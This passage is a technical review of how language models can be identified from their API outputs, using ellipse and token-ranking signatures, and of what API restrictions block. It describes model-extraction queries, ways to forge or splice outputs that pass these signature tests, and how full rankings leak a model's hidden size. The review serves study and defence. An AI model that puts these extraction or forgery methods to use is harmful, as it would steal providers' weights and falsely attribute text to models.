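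In every case, the output was closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. This was true even for Olmo 2 and its neighbouring checkpoint. The experiment shows that copying the subspace is not enough to pass the ellipse test. It doesn't show how the test would perform against a determined forger, because the researchers adjusted the outputs to match probabilities and did not try to bring them closer to the ellipse.

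### How many outputs determine the ellipse

A forger who wants to find the ellipse can fit one to genuine outputs. When d = 2, an ellipse has an equation of the form

ax² + bxy + cy² + ex + fy = 1.

Each genuine output gives values for x and y, and therefore one linear equation in the five unknown coefficients. Five outputs are normally enough to solve for them. For the four-token model, with y₁ and y₂ as the coordinates, the solution is a = 5, b = 1.2, c = 0.2 and e = f = 0, which is the earlier equation divided by 5.

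In d dimensions, the equation has d squares, d(d − 1)/2 products of two different coordinates, and d single coordinates. The total is

d + d(d − 1)/2 + d = d(d + 3)/2.

For d = 4,096, the forger needs 8,394,752 outputs, about 2,000 times as many as she needs for the subspace. Knowing that the model has no bias would reduce this number by only 4,096, because only the linear coefficients drop out.

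Far fewer outputs would not be enough for her. Finlayson and colleagues point out that many different ellipsoids pass through a smaller set of outputs, and almost any new point she proposes will lie off some of them. She could not determine from the outputs alone whether the true ellipsoid was one of those that miss the point.

### Recovering the ellipse of a small model

Because of ε, real outputs lie very slightly inside the ellipsoid, which can cause the fit to fail. Carlini and colleagues used a method that fits any quadratic surface, and on small models it sometimes returned one that was not an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues used an algorithm that can return only ellipsoids. On a randomly initialised model with ε set to zero, its errors were below 10⁻¹⁵.

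They then tried it on a trained model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. Because the model uses LayerNorm, recovering the ellipsoid required at least 2,079 outputs, but they used up to about 40,000. The mean squared error fell to 0.0157 for the amounts of stretching and 0.146 for the bias. The recovered rotation was at a distance of 0.312 from the true one, where zero is a perfect match. As they expected, ε made the recovered ellipsoid slightly too small. Additional outputs could not remove this error, so they helped less and less.

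The researchers compared the recovered parameters with the true ones but did not use them to forge outputs. A forger would need a very accurate ellipsoid. If it were 1% too small, the forged outputs would be at a distance of 0.01, and the verifier of a large model could probably require a much smaller distance. This is because the effect of ε shrinks with model size, and the lengths of Llama 3's normalised vectors cluster much more tightly around 1 than those of the small model.

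### Estimated cost for large models

Finlayson and colleagues did not extract the ellipse of any commercial model. They extrapolated all the costs and times below from OpenAI's September 2025 prices and from fits to much smaller ellipsoids.

| Model | Hidden size assumed | Outputs needed | Cost of outputs | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 | 4 years |
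| Llama, about 8 billion parameters | 4,096 | 8,394,752 | – | 254 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 | 10,813,574 | $150,699 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 | 16,167 years |

The cost grows slightly faster than d³. The forger needs about d²/2 outputs and, even after learning the subspace, has to read about d logprobs from each. She also needs longer prompts once she has used every one-token prompt. The figure for Llama 3 70B is hypothetical and assumes that each call costs as much as a gpt-4-turbo call.

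The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo uses a hidden size of 4,650, the upper limit from the 2024 measurement. If the true size is 4,096, the cost falls to about $103,000. However, the estimate assumes the logit-bias method, which OpenAI had already blocked. The best search without logprobs takes about 15 times as many calls, which would raise the cost to more than $2 million.

Fitting the ellipsoid for a model with hidden size d means solving about d²/2 equations with as many unknowns. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of that number, or d⁶, so doubling the hidden size multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on 64 CPUs for dimensions from 8 to 256, and it took minutes at most. They then fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to these times and extrapolated to larger models. Llama 3 70B's hidden size is 32 times the largest dimension they timed, so at that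 rate fitting its ellipsoid would take about a billion times as long. They warn that the results are only meant to give intuition.

The estimates in years also apply to one algorithm on one fairly small machine. A forger using the simpler method of Carlini and colleagues would mostly be solving ordinary linear equations. For d = 4,096, standard elimination takes about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which the fastest supercomputers could do in under ten minutes. The table of coefficients would fill about 560 terabytes, and rounding errors might ruin the answer. Still, this method's failures occurred on small models, where ε matters most. Fitting time is probably a good defence against an individual, but a weak one against a government or a large AI company. Such an attacker would find it harder to get eight million sufficiently detailed outputs from an API than to do the fitting.

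Finlayson and colleagues tried some shortcuts, but the memory requirements ruled out GPUs for large models, and approximate fitting methods made the recovered parameters far too inaccurate.

### Forging single outputs

A forger may not need the whole ellipsoid. The 2025 paper defines forgery as producing one new output that passes the test, given a set of genuine outputs and the ability to run the test. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to do this without fitting the ellipsoid, but they could not prove that none exists, so they call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than "unforgeable". Their 2026 paper on token rankings proves a hardness result for a different signature and describes forging single outputs as an open question for both signatures.

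One kind of forgery is trivial when a model has no bias β. The model's ellipsoid is then symmetric about the origin, so reversing the sign of every centred logprob in a genuine output gives another point on it. For the four-token model, (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5) becomes (0.5, −0.5, −1.5, 1.5), which also passes the check. This forgery has little practical use because it makes the least likely token the most likely, but it satisfies the definition of forgery and requires only one genuine output.

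A more useful forgery exploits the verifier's answers. The failed output (0, 2, 0, −2) has a hidden vector that is too short, and multiplying the output by 1.118 puts it on the ellipse. This keeps the tokens in the same order, so the output still favours token 2. The forger doesn't know the right factor, but she can work it out in one or two attempts if the verifier tells her the distance.

If the verifier reveals only whether an output passes, the forger can still guess the right factor. Suppose the model has no bias, the verifier accepts distances up to 0.0001, and the factor is between one half and two. About 7,000 guesses, each larger than the last by the same ratio, would cover that range. This is far less work than collecting 8.4 million outputs and fitting an ellipsoid. The verifier therefore has to keep the distances secret and limit the number of attempts, and a public website that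 tested outputs automatically would be a poor idea.

### A secret ellipse as a key

Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipse like a cryptographic message authentication code. The sender and receiver of a message share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag from each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to confirm that the tags match. In the proposed scheme, the ellipse is the key, the logprobs are the message, and their position on the ellipse serves as the tag.

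They imagine a law that requires providers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. A user then sues over a harmful output, and the provider denies producing it. The third party checks whether the logprobs the user saved lie on the provider's ellipse. It can do this without the user's prompt or the model's earlier layers, but the provider must reveal the final layer up to a rotation or reflection.

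As with any shared key, whoever can check outputs can also forge them. A dishonest third party could frame the provider, and a leak would make every later match worthless. For the same reason, the scheme does not protect open-weight models, whose ellipses anyone can calculate. The third party would also need a new ellipse whenever the provider changed the final layer, and the user would need to have saved thousands of logprobs for every token of the answer.

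Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary authentication code would give stronger guarantees. They also mention zkLLM, a cryptographic method that can prove a particular model produced an output without revealing anything about the model, but it makes the model much more expensive to run. The ellipse's advantage is that providers don't have to change how they run their models. This advantage is small in the lawsuit example, because a law that could make a provider hand over its ellipse and return logprobs could also make it attach an authentication code to each answer. The ellipse is more valuable for outputs that already exist, since they carry the signature even if nobody planned to check for it when they were generated.

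### Splicing genuine outputs together

The ellipse test checks each token's logprobs separately, so an attacker can fool it without forging any logprobs. Suppose someone wants to make it look as though a model wrote a ten-token threat. She collects genuine sets of logprobs from the model until she has one for each token of the threat, in which that token is the most likely. She then arranges the sets in order. All ten pass the test, although the model never wrote the threat.

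Finlayson and colleagues reply that the provider could give the verifier a database of everything its model has produced, in which the ten outputs would not appear in this order. They concede that this may cost too much at scale. A verifier with such a database would also have little need for the ellipse, because she could look up the disputed answer.

The other reply relies on a trained program that can reconstruct much of the earlier text from logprobs. Text reconstructed from the later logprobs should resemble the earlier part of the answer if the answer is genuine, but if it is spliced, the text should resemble whatever the attacker used to obtain those logprobs. The researchers suggest checking whether the second half of a sequence makes the first half seem likely, but they did not test this on spliced sequences.

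An attacker could try to defeat this check by asking the model to repeat the threat word for word. If the model complied, every output would be genuine and in the right order, and each would follow the correct earlier tokens. The attacker would only have to hide her request. The ellipse test doesn't use the prompt, so it can't reveal the request. The verifier would have to reconstruct it from the logprobs.

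### Temperature, truncation and quantisation

Providers often process logits before returning them, or run a model at reduced precision. A temperature setting divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, which shrinks the ellipse if T is greater than 1. With T = 2, every output of the four-token model has a recovered length of 0.5 instead of 1. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the signature remains detectable because all the outputs are still at the same distance from the original ellipse. This is true for a model with no bias, but if there is a bias, changing the temperature also moves the centre of the ellipsoid, so the distances vary and the verifier has to undo the temperature before measuring them.

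She should not accept a single output at an unknown temperature. The forged output (0, 2, 0, −2) is exactly what the four-token model would produce with h = (−√5, 0) and T = 1.118. If the model has no bias, every output in its subspace, except the one that gives all tokens equal probability, fits the ellipse at some temperature, so the ellipse test becomes no stricter than the linear one. The test works again with several outputs at the same unknown temperature, because one value of T has to fit them all.

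Truncation, or returning only the top k tokens, doesn't affect the test as long as k is greater than d. With fewer tokens, the verifier can't recover the whole hidden vector and sees only a projection of the ellipse. In the four-token model, suppose she sees only the logprobs of tokens 3 and 2, which differ by h₁. On a circle of radius √5, h₁ must be between −2.236 and 2.236, so a difference of 3 would prove that the output came from another model. Many other models could also produce a difference of 1, so that value wouldn't show which model the output came from.

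Finlayson and colleagues expect quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, to have no effect because providers generally leave the final layer alone, but they did not test this. The argument seems sound for the earlier layers, since a rounding error there changes the direction of the hidden vector but normalisation restores its length. If a provider did round W, the model would have a slightly different ellipse in a slightly different subspace, and the verifier would need the new ellipse.

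Rounding the logits, as OpenAI appears to do for GPT-4o, would scatter the outputs around the ellipse. The verifier would then have to accept larger distances, which would help a forger trying to guess the right factor. At a tolerance of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, she would need about 70 guesses instead of 7,000.

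## The token-ranking signature, which needs no probabilities

Temperature and the unknown constant c change a model's logprobs but not the order of its tokens. In June 2026, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues showed that this order alone can identify a model. Their test works on an API that returns no probabilities if the API reveals how several hundred or several thousand tokens rank. They call the signature unforgeable because they proved that finding another model with the same signature is NP-hard.

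A ranking is feasible for a model if at least one hidden vector h puts the logits Wh in that order. In the four-token model, the logit of token 1 is always halfway between the logits of tokens 2 and 4, so token 1 can never rank above both or below both. This rules out 16 of the 24 possible rankings, and the other 8 are all feasible. Changing the last row of W from (2, −1) to (2, −1.1) makes 4 more feasible. The table lists half of the rankings, in the order they appear as h turns anticlockwise from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The other half are the same rankings reversed, because replacing h with −h reverses the order of the logits.

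| Ranking, highest first | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | Feasible | Feasible |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | Feasible | Feasible |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | Infeasible | Feasible |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | Infeasible | Feasible |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | Feasible | Feasible |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | Feasible | Feasible |

The two extra rankings occur only within a 2.7° range of directions for h, so the original model's test would detect very few of the altered model's outputs. Full-size models are much easier to tell apart because they have far more tokens to rank than h has entries.

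### How few rankings are feasible

Suppose the rows of W have no special alignment like the one that keeps token 1 between tokens 2 and 4. The number of feasible rankings then depends only on v and d. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, point out that different weights change which rankings are feasible but not how many. If Q(v, d) is the number, then

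Q(v, d) = Q(v − 1, d) + (v − 1) × Q(v − 1, d − 1).

The first term counts the rankings before the last token is added to the vocabulary. Each ranking corresponds to a region of hidden vectors, and the new token splits some of these regions along the boundaries where it ties with one of the v − 1 old tokens. On each boundary, the two tied tokens count as one and h has one fewer dimension, so the boundary has Q(v − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, which adds one ranking.

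Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues illustrate the count with a random 7-by-3 matrix. Six tokens have 172 feasible rankings in three dimensions and 30 in two, so seven tokens have 172 + 6 × 30 = 352 in three dimensions.

| Vocabulary size | Hidden size | Feasible rankings | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 352 | 5,040 |
| 32,000 | 400 | 4.4 × 10²⁶⁰⁸ | about 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ |

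They also prove that when v is at least 2d, the feasible share shrinks faster than exponentially as d grows. A randomly shuffled vocabulary would therefore practically never pass a real model's test. Another language model's ranking is not random, however, and will probably have many of the same tokens near the top, so only experiments can show how well rankings separate similar models.

### Testing a ranking

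To test a top-k list against a known W, the verifier looks for a hidden vector that produces it. Each token on the list must beat the next one, which gives k − 1 inequalities. The last token on the list must beat every unlisted token, which gives v − k more. If token i has to beat token j, the inequality is

(row i of W − row j of W) · h > 0.

A list of any length gives v − 1 inequalities in d unknowns. For a list of 2,481 tokens from Olmo 3 8B, 2,480 inequalities concern the order within the list and the other 97,871 concern the tokens left out.

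Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear inequalities, can determine whether any h satisfies them all. Grivas and colleagues had already used it to test whether a given token can ever come first. Their program searches for the largest ball of hidden vectors in which every inequality holds, with each entry of h limited to between −100 and 100 to keep the ball finite. The centre of that ball is a hidden vector that gives the required result, and if no ball fits, the result is infeasible.

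An infeasible ranking always implies a contradiction that anyone can check. The ranking 3, 1, 2, 4 requires ℓ₁ > ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ > ℓ₄. Adding these inequalities gives 2ℓ₁ > ℓ₂ + ℓ₄, but in the original four-token model 2ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ + ℓ₄.

As with the linear and ellipse signatures, the verifier doesn't need the prompt, and a single output can be enough.

### Why short lists identify nothing

A list of only one token excludes almost no model. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that the softmax bottleneck does not restrict which token comes first if d is at least 2. For example, if the rows of W are evenly spaced around a circle, each token comes first when h points at its row. Trained matrices need not have this layout, and in the four-token model token 1 can never come first. But Grivas and colleagues found such tokens in only 13 of 150 public models, all of them translation systems, and the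 tokens were rare.

Adding a few more tokens hardly helps. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random final layer can produce accurate probabilities for the top m tokens when m is fairly large. A model that can produce the right probabilities for its top tokens can also rank them correctly, so lists of that length rule out little or nothing.

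*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) shows that a model with a well-chosen W can split nearly all the probability equally among any k tokens if and only if the hidden size d is at least 2k. With random weights, a d proportional to k log(v/k) is enough.

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues tested when random top-k lists become infeasible, using random matrices with 10,000 rows and 100 columns. Most lists were feasible at k = 9, but few were at k = 16. At k = 16, k times the natural logarithm of v/k is 103, which is close to the hidden size of 100. If the same relation held for a matrix shaped like Olmo 3 8B's, random lists would become infeasible at roughly 900 tokens. This extrapolation is loose, but the 5 or 20 tokens an API typically returns are clearly far too few.

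A list shorter than d can be infeasible because every unlisted token must rank below the last one on the list. Any d + 1 tokens can normally appear in any order if the rest of the vocabulary is ignored, but a hidden vector that puts the listed tokens in the right order will usually rank some unlisted token among them.

### Experiments on Pythia and Olmo

The full ranking is extremely sensitive to the weights. A single training step on Pythia-70M changed no weight by more than 0.000122, yet it made every full ranking that the researchers tested infeasible. The largest change was probably a single rounding step in FP16, a common 16-bit format, because it is almost exactly 2⁻¹³, the gap between neighbouring FP16 numbers from 0.125 to 0.25.

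Such a small change has a large effect because the logits are close together. Pythia-70M has about 50,000 tokens, and if their logits cover a range of 20, the average gap between neighbours is 0.0004, so a slight change to W swaps many neighbouring tokens. A different h could put some of them back in order, but it has only 512 numbers to correct the order of 50,000 tokens.

Shorter lists are less sensitive. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-70M, one trained on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. They tested 100 rankings from the second version against the first, and 50 were infeasible when they used the top 370 tokens.

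They also separated Olmo 3 8B from its Instruct version, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. One ranking was enough, at k = 2,481. The residual test would need more than 4,096 logprobs to rule out either model, so here the ranking test works with a shorter list and without probabilities. It can do so because a top-k list also contains information about the tokens that are missing from it. (An API that returned logprobs for the same 2,481 tokens would reveal their order too, so it would support the ranking test as well.)

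Longer lists can only make the test stricter, because if the top 2,481 tokens are in an infeasible order, adding the next token cannot make the order feasible. Each ranking therefore has a single length at which it first excludes a given model. The verifier can find that length by binary search, which takes about 17 linear programs for Olmo's vocabulary.

### Why the signature is hard to copy

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues define forgery here as finding a matrix with the same feasible rankings as the target model. Their proof that this is hard uses models with d = 2. Each row of W is then a point in the plane, and h is a direction. A token's rank depends on how far its point lies in that direction, so the ranking changes whenever h turns past a direction in which two points lie equally far.

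The rankings that appear during a half-turn form what mathematicians call an allowable sequence, in which every pair of tokens swaps exactly once and each step reverses one or more separate runs of neighbouring tokens. The table for the four-token models lists two such sequences but omits the final ranking, 2, 1, 3, 4, which both models reach at the half-turn. In the altered model, the tokens swap one pair at a time. In the original, points 1, 2 and 4 lie on a line, so they become level together and the ranking goes straight from 3, 4, 1, 2 to 3, 2, 1, 4.

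To copy the signature of a two-dimensional model, a forger has to find points that produce its allowable sequence. Some sequences satisfy all the rules but come from no set of points. Goodman and Pollack discovered the best-known example, the "bad pentagon". In a regular pentagon with corners 1 to 5, each side is parallel to a diagonal. Side 1–2, for instance, is parallel to diagonal 5–3, so corners 1 and 2 swap at the same moment as corners 5 and 3. The rules allow either swap to come first, and in the bad pentagon the side's swap comes first for all five pairs of parallel side and diagonal.

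This is impossible for real points. If h turns in a suitable direction, the first side's swap can come early only if corner 5 is farther than corner 3 from the line through corners 1 and 2. Triangle 5-1-2 must then have a larger area than triangle 1-2-3, since they share the side 1–2. By the same argument for the other sides, 1-2-3 must be larger than 2-3-4, and so on, until 4-5-1 must be larger than 5-1-2, which would make triangle 5-1-2 larger than itself.

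The contradiction for five points takes only a few lines, but no fast method is known for deciding in general whether an allowable sequence comes from a set of points. Hoffmann and Merckx (2018), in *A universality theorem for allowable sequences with applications*, proved that this problem is complete for ∃R, the class of problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class contains every problem in NP. The result holds even if each step swaps only two tokens.

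A general method for copying ranking signatures would solve this problem when d = 2, so copying is at least as hard. By contrast, the ellipse that Finlayson and colleagues used can be recovered in polynomial time, although at great expense.

### What the hardness proof leaves open

The proof concerns the worst case. It shows that no fast method can copy every possible signature unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, but the signatures of trained models could still be easy to copy. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues say they know of no result on the average difficulty of ∃R problems, and they do not claim cryptographic security.

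∃R problems are hard partly for a reason that probably doesn't apply to language models. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) describes problems whose solutions have coordinates that take exponentially many bits to write down. The forger of a real model knows that a short solution exists, because the company stores W in numbers of perhaps 16 bits each. The search could still be NP-hard, but it may look nothing like the worst cases in the proof.

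A forger may only need to match the rankings that someone will check. This is easy if she knows them in advance and there are at most d of them. She fills the first column of W with any numbers that put the tokens in the first ranking's order, the second column with numbers for the second ranking, and so on. The hidden vector (1, 0, 0, …) then produces the first ranking, (0, 1, 0, …) produces the second, and all of them are feasible. A checker can detect the forgery only by using rankings the forger didn't know in advance, or more than d that she did.

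The researchers' fitting experiment used a 128-by-64 matrix. The column trick already matches 64 rankings for a matrix of that shape, so a fit is informative only if it matches more than 64. Olmo 3 8B's final layer has about 50,000 times as many entries, so the experiment can't establish how hard that layer would be to forge.

An approximate copy of W might be good enough if the verifier uses short lists. Tiny errors in W make the full ranking wrong, but a matrix close to the true one can share nearly all of its feasible top-k lists when k is small. The accuracy a forger needs therefore depends on k, and the hardness proof covers only exact reproduction of the whole feasible set, not intermediate accuracy.

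The proof also does not rule out forging a single output without knowing W. If the model has no bias, the sign reversal used for the ellipse works here too, since reversing a genuine full ranking gives another feasible one. As with the ellipse, anyone who knows W can produce false outputs at will.

An exact copy of the output subspace, calculated from logprobs, would work just as well, because two matrices with the same subspace have the same feasible rankings. In practice, measurement errors would interfere. When Carlini and colleagues recovered ada's final layer from logprobs, their typical error was 0.0005, about four times the largest weight change that destroyed Pythia-70M's signature.

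### What thousands of rankings reveal

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues show that an attacker who can't copy the signature can still approximate both the hidden size and the output subspace from a large number of full rankings. The attacker uses the singular-value method of Carlini and colleagues, with ranks in place of logits. They take each token's position in the ranking, subtract the mean position, (v + 1)/2, and stack the results in a matrix. The singular values drop sharply after the dth, and the first d directions approximately span the columns of W.

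This works because tokens whose logits rise and fall together also rise and fall together in the rankings. If two logits follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, an exact formula connects the ordinary correlation ρ between them with the correlation ρₛ between their ranks:

ρ = 2 sin(πρₛ / 6).

The attacker estimates ρₛ for every pair of tokens and converts it to ρ. The matrix of ρ values has rank d because the logits all come from the same d numbers in h. If every token's logit has the same variance across contexts, the matrix has the same column space as W, even if some tokens are more likely than others on average.

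Converting every pair takes on the order of nv² + v³ steps for n rankings, which is impractical for a large vocabulary. If most correlations are weak, the conversion is almost linear. For ρ = 0.2, the exact formula gives ρₛ = 0.1913, and the linear approximation gives 0.1910. The attacker can then skip the conversion and work directly with the ranks, in time proportional to ndv.

One main assumption, that tokens' logits vary by similar amounts, held for most tokens across 66,000 real hidden vectors, but a small group varied less. The other, that hidden vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, was only a rough approximation. When the researchers plotted 10,000 real hidden vectors along their two main directions, the distribution looked markedly different from a Gaussian.

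They then tried the attack on the version of Pythia-70M trained on deduplicated data. In an idealised test they generated up to 65,536 Gaussian hidden vectors, and in a realistic test they used hidden vectors from documents in the Pile. The attack worked fairly well in both cases and improved with more rankings.

The recovered matrix was nevertheless useless for forgery. Its feasible rankings hardly overlapped with the real model's, and lists of 360 to 390 tokens were enough to tell the two apart. By this measure, it matched the final model less closely than the second-to-last training checkpoint did. In the idealised test, the error fell so slowly that getting close to zero would take an exponential number of rankings, if it is possible at all. Real hidden vectors violate the test's assumptions, which adds a further error that more data can't remove.

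The hardness proof and the attack are therefore compatible. A company can rely on the rankings' sensitivity to small errors to prevent others from copying its signature, but full rankings still leak its model's hidden size.

### A middle range for k

A provider could avoid most of this leak by returning lists long enough to identify the model but too short to reveal much of W. To find such a range, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues repeated the attack with top-k lists, giving all unlisted tokens the same rank. The recovered matrix became more accurate as k grew, but k had to reach about 16,000 before the matrix was closer to the target than the final layer of the other Pythia-70M, trained with duplicates, was.

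Since half of the rankings already excluded the other model at k = 370, this leaves a range of roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens. But a verifier would need more than 370 tokens to tell apart two neighbouring checkpoints, and an attacker with more rankings might recover W from fewer than 16,000.

As a simple rule, the researchers suggest setting k equal to d, which is 512 for Pythia-70M and 4,096 for Olmo 3 8B. At that length, only extremely similar models still pass each other's tests. For Olmo too, the matrix recovered at k = d was less accurate than the comparison model's. But a provider known to follow the rule would reveal its hidden size, so a provider that wants to keep it secret should choose a different k in the range.

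The upper limit also depends on a fairly lenient standard of secrecy, under which a recovered matrix is harmless if a related public model would serve the attacker equally well. Most commercial models have no related public model, so even a poor approximation of their W would be new information.

### Checking a leaked final layer

Rankings could help determine whether leaked weights are genuine. Suppose someone publishes weights and claims that a company uses them in its commercial model. The final layer is a 100,352-by-4,096 matrix, and the company's API returns the top 4,096 tokens in order, without probabilities. A journalist sends the API her own prompts and tests each ranking against the matrix.

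If the rankings are infeasible, the model behind the API does not use that exact matrix. The file could still be an earlier checkpoint, or the company could have fine-tuned the model since the leak, so a failed test doesn't prove that the file is a hoax. Rounding can also cause failures. If the API computes its logits in BF16, thousands of tokens may be tied, and a test with the leaked matrix could easily reject the order in which the API puts them. The journalist can allow for small errors in the order, but this makes the test weaker.

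If fresh rankings are feasible at k = 4,096, the file almost certainly contains the company's final layer or a very close relative. A hoaxer could have used the column trick to match up to 4,096 past rankings, but she could not have prepared for prompts the journalist had not yet chosen. A few feasible lists of 20 tokens would not be evidence of a match.

Even a convincing match is evidence about only the final layer. The hoaxer might have combined a genuine final layer with worthless earlier layers, and the journalist would have to run the whole model and compare its answers to find out. A match also doesn't prove that anyone leaked anything, since the file could be an open model that the company used to build its product.

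The journalist must also collect the rankings herself, because anyone with the file can invent feasible ones.

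## API restrictions and which signatures each one blocks

Several providers now show customers less of each output than they did in early 2024. Before publishing their attack, Carlini and colleagues shared it with every service they knew to be vulnerable. They report in their announcement of the results that Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period and that OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. They don't describe Google's change beyond saying that it blocks the attack or makes it more expensive.

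OpenAI's customers worked out the details of its change from their own results. One had been using a bias of 100 to fill the list of top logprobs with tokens of his choice. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, he reported that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned logprobs, so customers could no longer use it to control which tokens were listed. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a contributor reported that the same had been true of negative biases since about 4 March, and that the list could now have 20 tokens instead of 5.

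An earlier change had already made the attack more expensive. Carlini and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", an API option that repeated the prompt, though it still allowed each option separately. Combining them had returned the top logprobs at every position in the prompt, so one long call could have covered hundreds of contexts.

### Which providers return logprobs

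Zhang and colleagues, who inferred number formats from 20 logprobs, got the logprobs from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite as well as from OpenAI's models. Taken literally, then, Finlayson and colleagues' claim in their 2025 paper on the ellipse signature seems too strong. They wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to logprobs, and only for a handful of models.

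Google may have withdrawn this access before the ellipse paper appeared, but more likely Finlayson and colleagues meant a stricter kind of access. Their method needs the logprobs of at least d tokens of the customer's choice, so twenty logprobs from Gemini would not be enough. They argue that OpenAI's API qualifies because logit bias lets a customer find the logprob of any token.

Many frontier models' APIs seem to return a list of 20 logprobs, according to *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026). But many services return none. Chauvin and colleagues got logprobs from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, and Wu and colleagues got none from DeepSeek's API for DeepSeek-V3. If the ellipse paper is right, Anthropic's customers get none either. All this evidence comes from researchers' accounts of models released in 2025 or earlier, and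 access can differ between models from the same company.

### The restrictions compared

The table gives the approximate number of calls each task would take for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. The last two columns assume that the tester already has the final layer, for example from a leaked file, and wants to know whether one output came from that layer. The ranking test uses the top 2,481 tokens, which was enough to distinguish Olmo 3 8B from its Instruct version.

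| What the API allows | Measuring the hidden size | Linear or ellipse test | Ranking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias that changes the top five logprobs | 4.2 million | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Bias that changes only the chosen token | 62 million | 15,000 | 370,000 |
| Top 20 logprobs, no bias | Rough estimate only | Blocked | Blocked |
| The first row, with 819 biased calls per prompt | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
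| Unlimited bans, no logprobs | 410 million | Blocked | 2,481 |
| Up to 300 bans, no logprobs | Not tested | Blocked | Blocked |
| Unlimited bans that change the top 20 logprobs | 22 million | 220 | 130 |

At the earlier price of $5 per million calls, measuring the hidden size costs $21 in the first row, about $310 in the second and about $2,000 with bans alone. In the first two rows, the ranking test costs more than the others because the tester needs a complete output to know that every unlisted token ranks below the listed ones.

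### Removing logprobs, or forbidding them together with bias

If a provider removes logprobs but keeps logit bias, a customer can still get all four kinds of information, but has to use Carlini and colleagues' slower search, which costs about 15 times as much. The extra cost matters most for extracting the ellipse, which was already too expensive for most people.

The search recovers logits with an error of about 0.000004, which is accurate enough for the linear test but would put some tokens in the wrong order. In Pythia-70M, neighbouring logits are about 0.0004 apart on average, so roughly one pair in a hundred would swap, and the full ranking would fail its test. Shorter lists should be safer, because the logits of the most likely tokens are farther apart.

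Carlini and colleagues also suggest rejecting any request that uses both logit bias and logprobs, as OpenAI had done with echo and logprobs. This would block little more than removing logprobs would, because a customer can run the whole search with bias alone. OpenAI's change in March 2024 has almost the same effect. Customers can still use both options in one request, but the returned logprobs don't reflect the bias.

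### Removing logit bias and capping k

Capping k, the number of logprobs an API returns, does little to hide the logits while logit bias still changes the logprobs, because a customer can recover every logit even from an API that returns a single logprob. If the API doesn't allow bias, what a customer can recover depends almost entirely on the cap.

If an API returns at most 20 entries per output, practically any large model could have produced them. Collecting more outputs does not help identify the model, because each output comes from a new hidden vector.

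If a provider returned thousands of logprobs and then gradually lowered that number, k, the linear test would fail first because it needs more than d + 1 tokens. The ellipse test would fail next, once k dropped just below d + 1. The ranking test would last the longest because it can work with fewer than d tokens.

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias. Ellis and colleagues tried a sampling method in 2026, but it is very expensive and gives only a rough estimate of the hidden size. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, could also leak logits. At a high temperature, the model chooses unlikely tokens more often, so sampling them would take fewer queries.

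Removing logit bias inconveniences ordinary customers, who use it to block unwanted words, force answers into a required format, and imitate the effects of fine-tuning without changing the model. Returning log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens inconveniences far fewer people, since few applications need those of tokens far down the ranking.

### What a top-k list leaves undetermined

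In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much distributions with the same top-k list can differ. They measured this by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of tokens. A value of 0 means the list determines the distribution completely, and 1 is the maximum.

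Suppose the API returns scores that are correct up to an unknown constant. Let τ be the lowest listed score and Z the sum of the exponentials of all the listed scores. No unlisted token can have a score above τ, so the v − k unlisted tokens can together add at most (v − k)exp(τ) to Z. In one extreme case they add this maximum, and in the other they add nothing. The distance between these two cases is

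U = (v − k)exp(τ) / (Z + (v − k)exp(τ)).

If the four-token model's API returns a score of 3 for token 3 and a score of 2 for token 2, Z is e³ + e², or 27.5. The two hidden tokens can add at most 2e², or 14.8, so U is 14.8 / (27.5 + 14.8), or 0.35.

Normalised logprobs narrow the range of possible distributions. The listed probabilities are 0.644 and 0.237, so the customer knows that the hidden tokens' probabilities sum to 0.119, but not how that total is divided. All of it could belong to token 1 or all of it to token 4, and the distance between those two distributions is 0.119.

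Nie and colleagues measured both quantities on a small Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. With 20 tokens, the average distance was 0.908 for unnormalised scores and 0.176 for normalised logprobs. Their main results use the first figure, but the second is the relevant one for an API that returns ordinary logprobs. With 100 unnormalised scores, the average distance was still 0.809.

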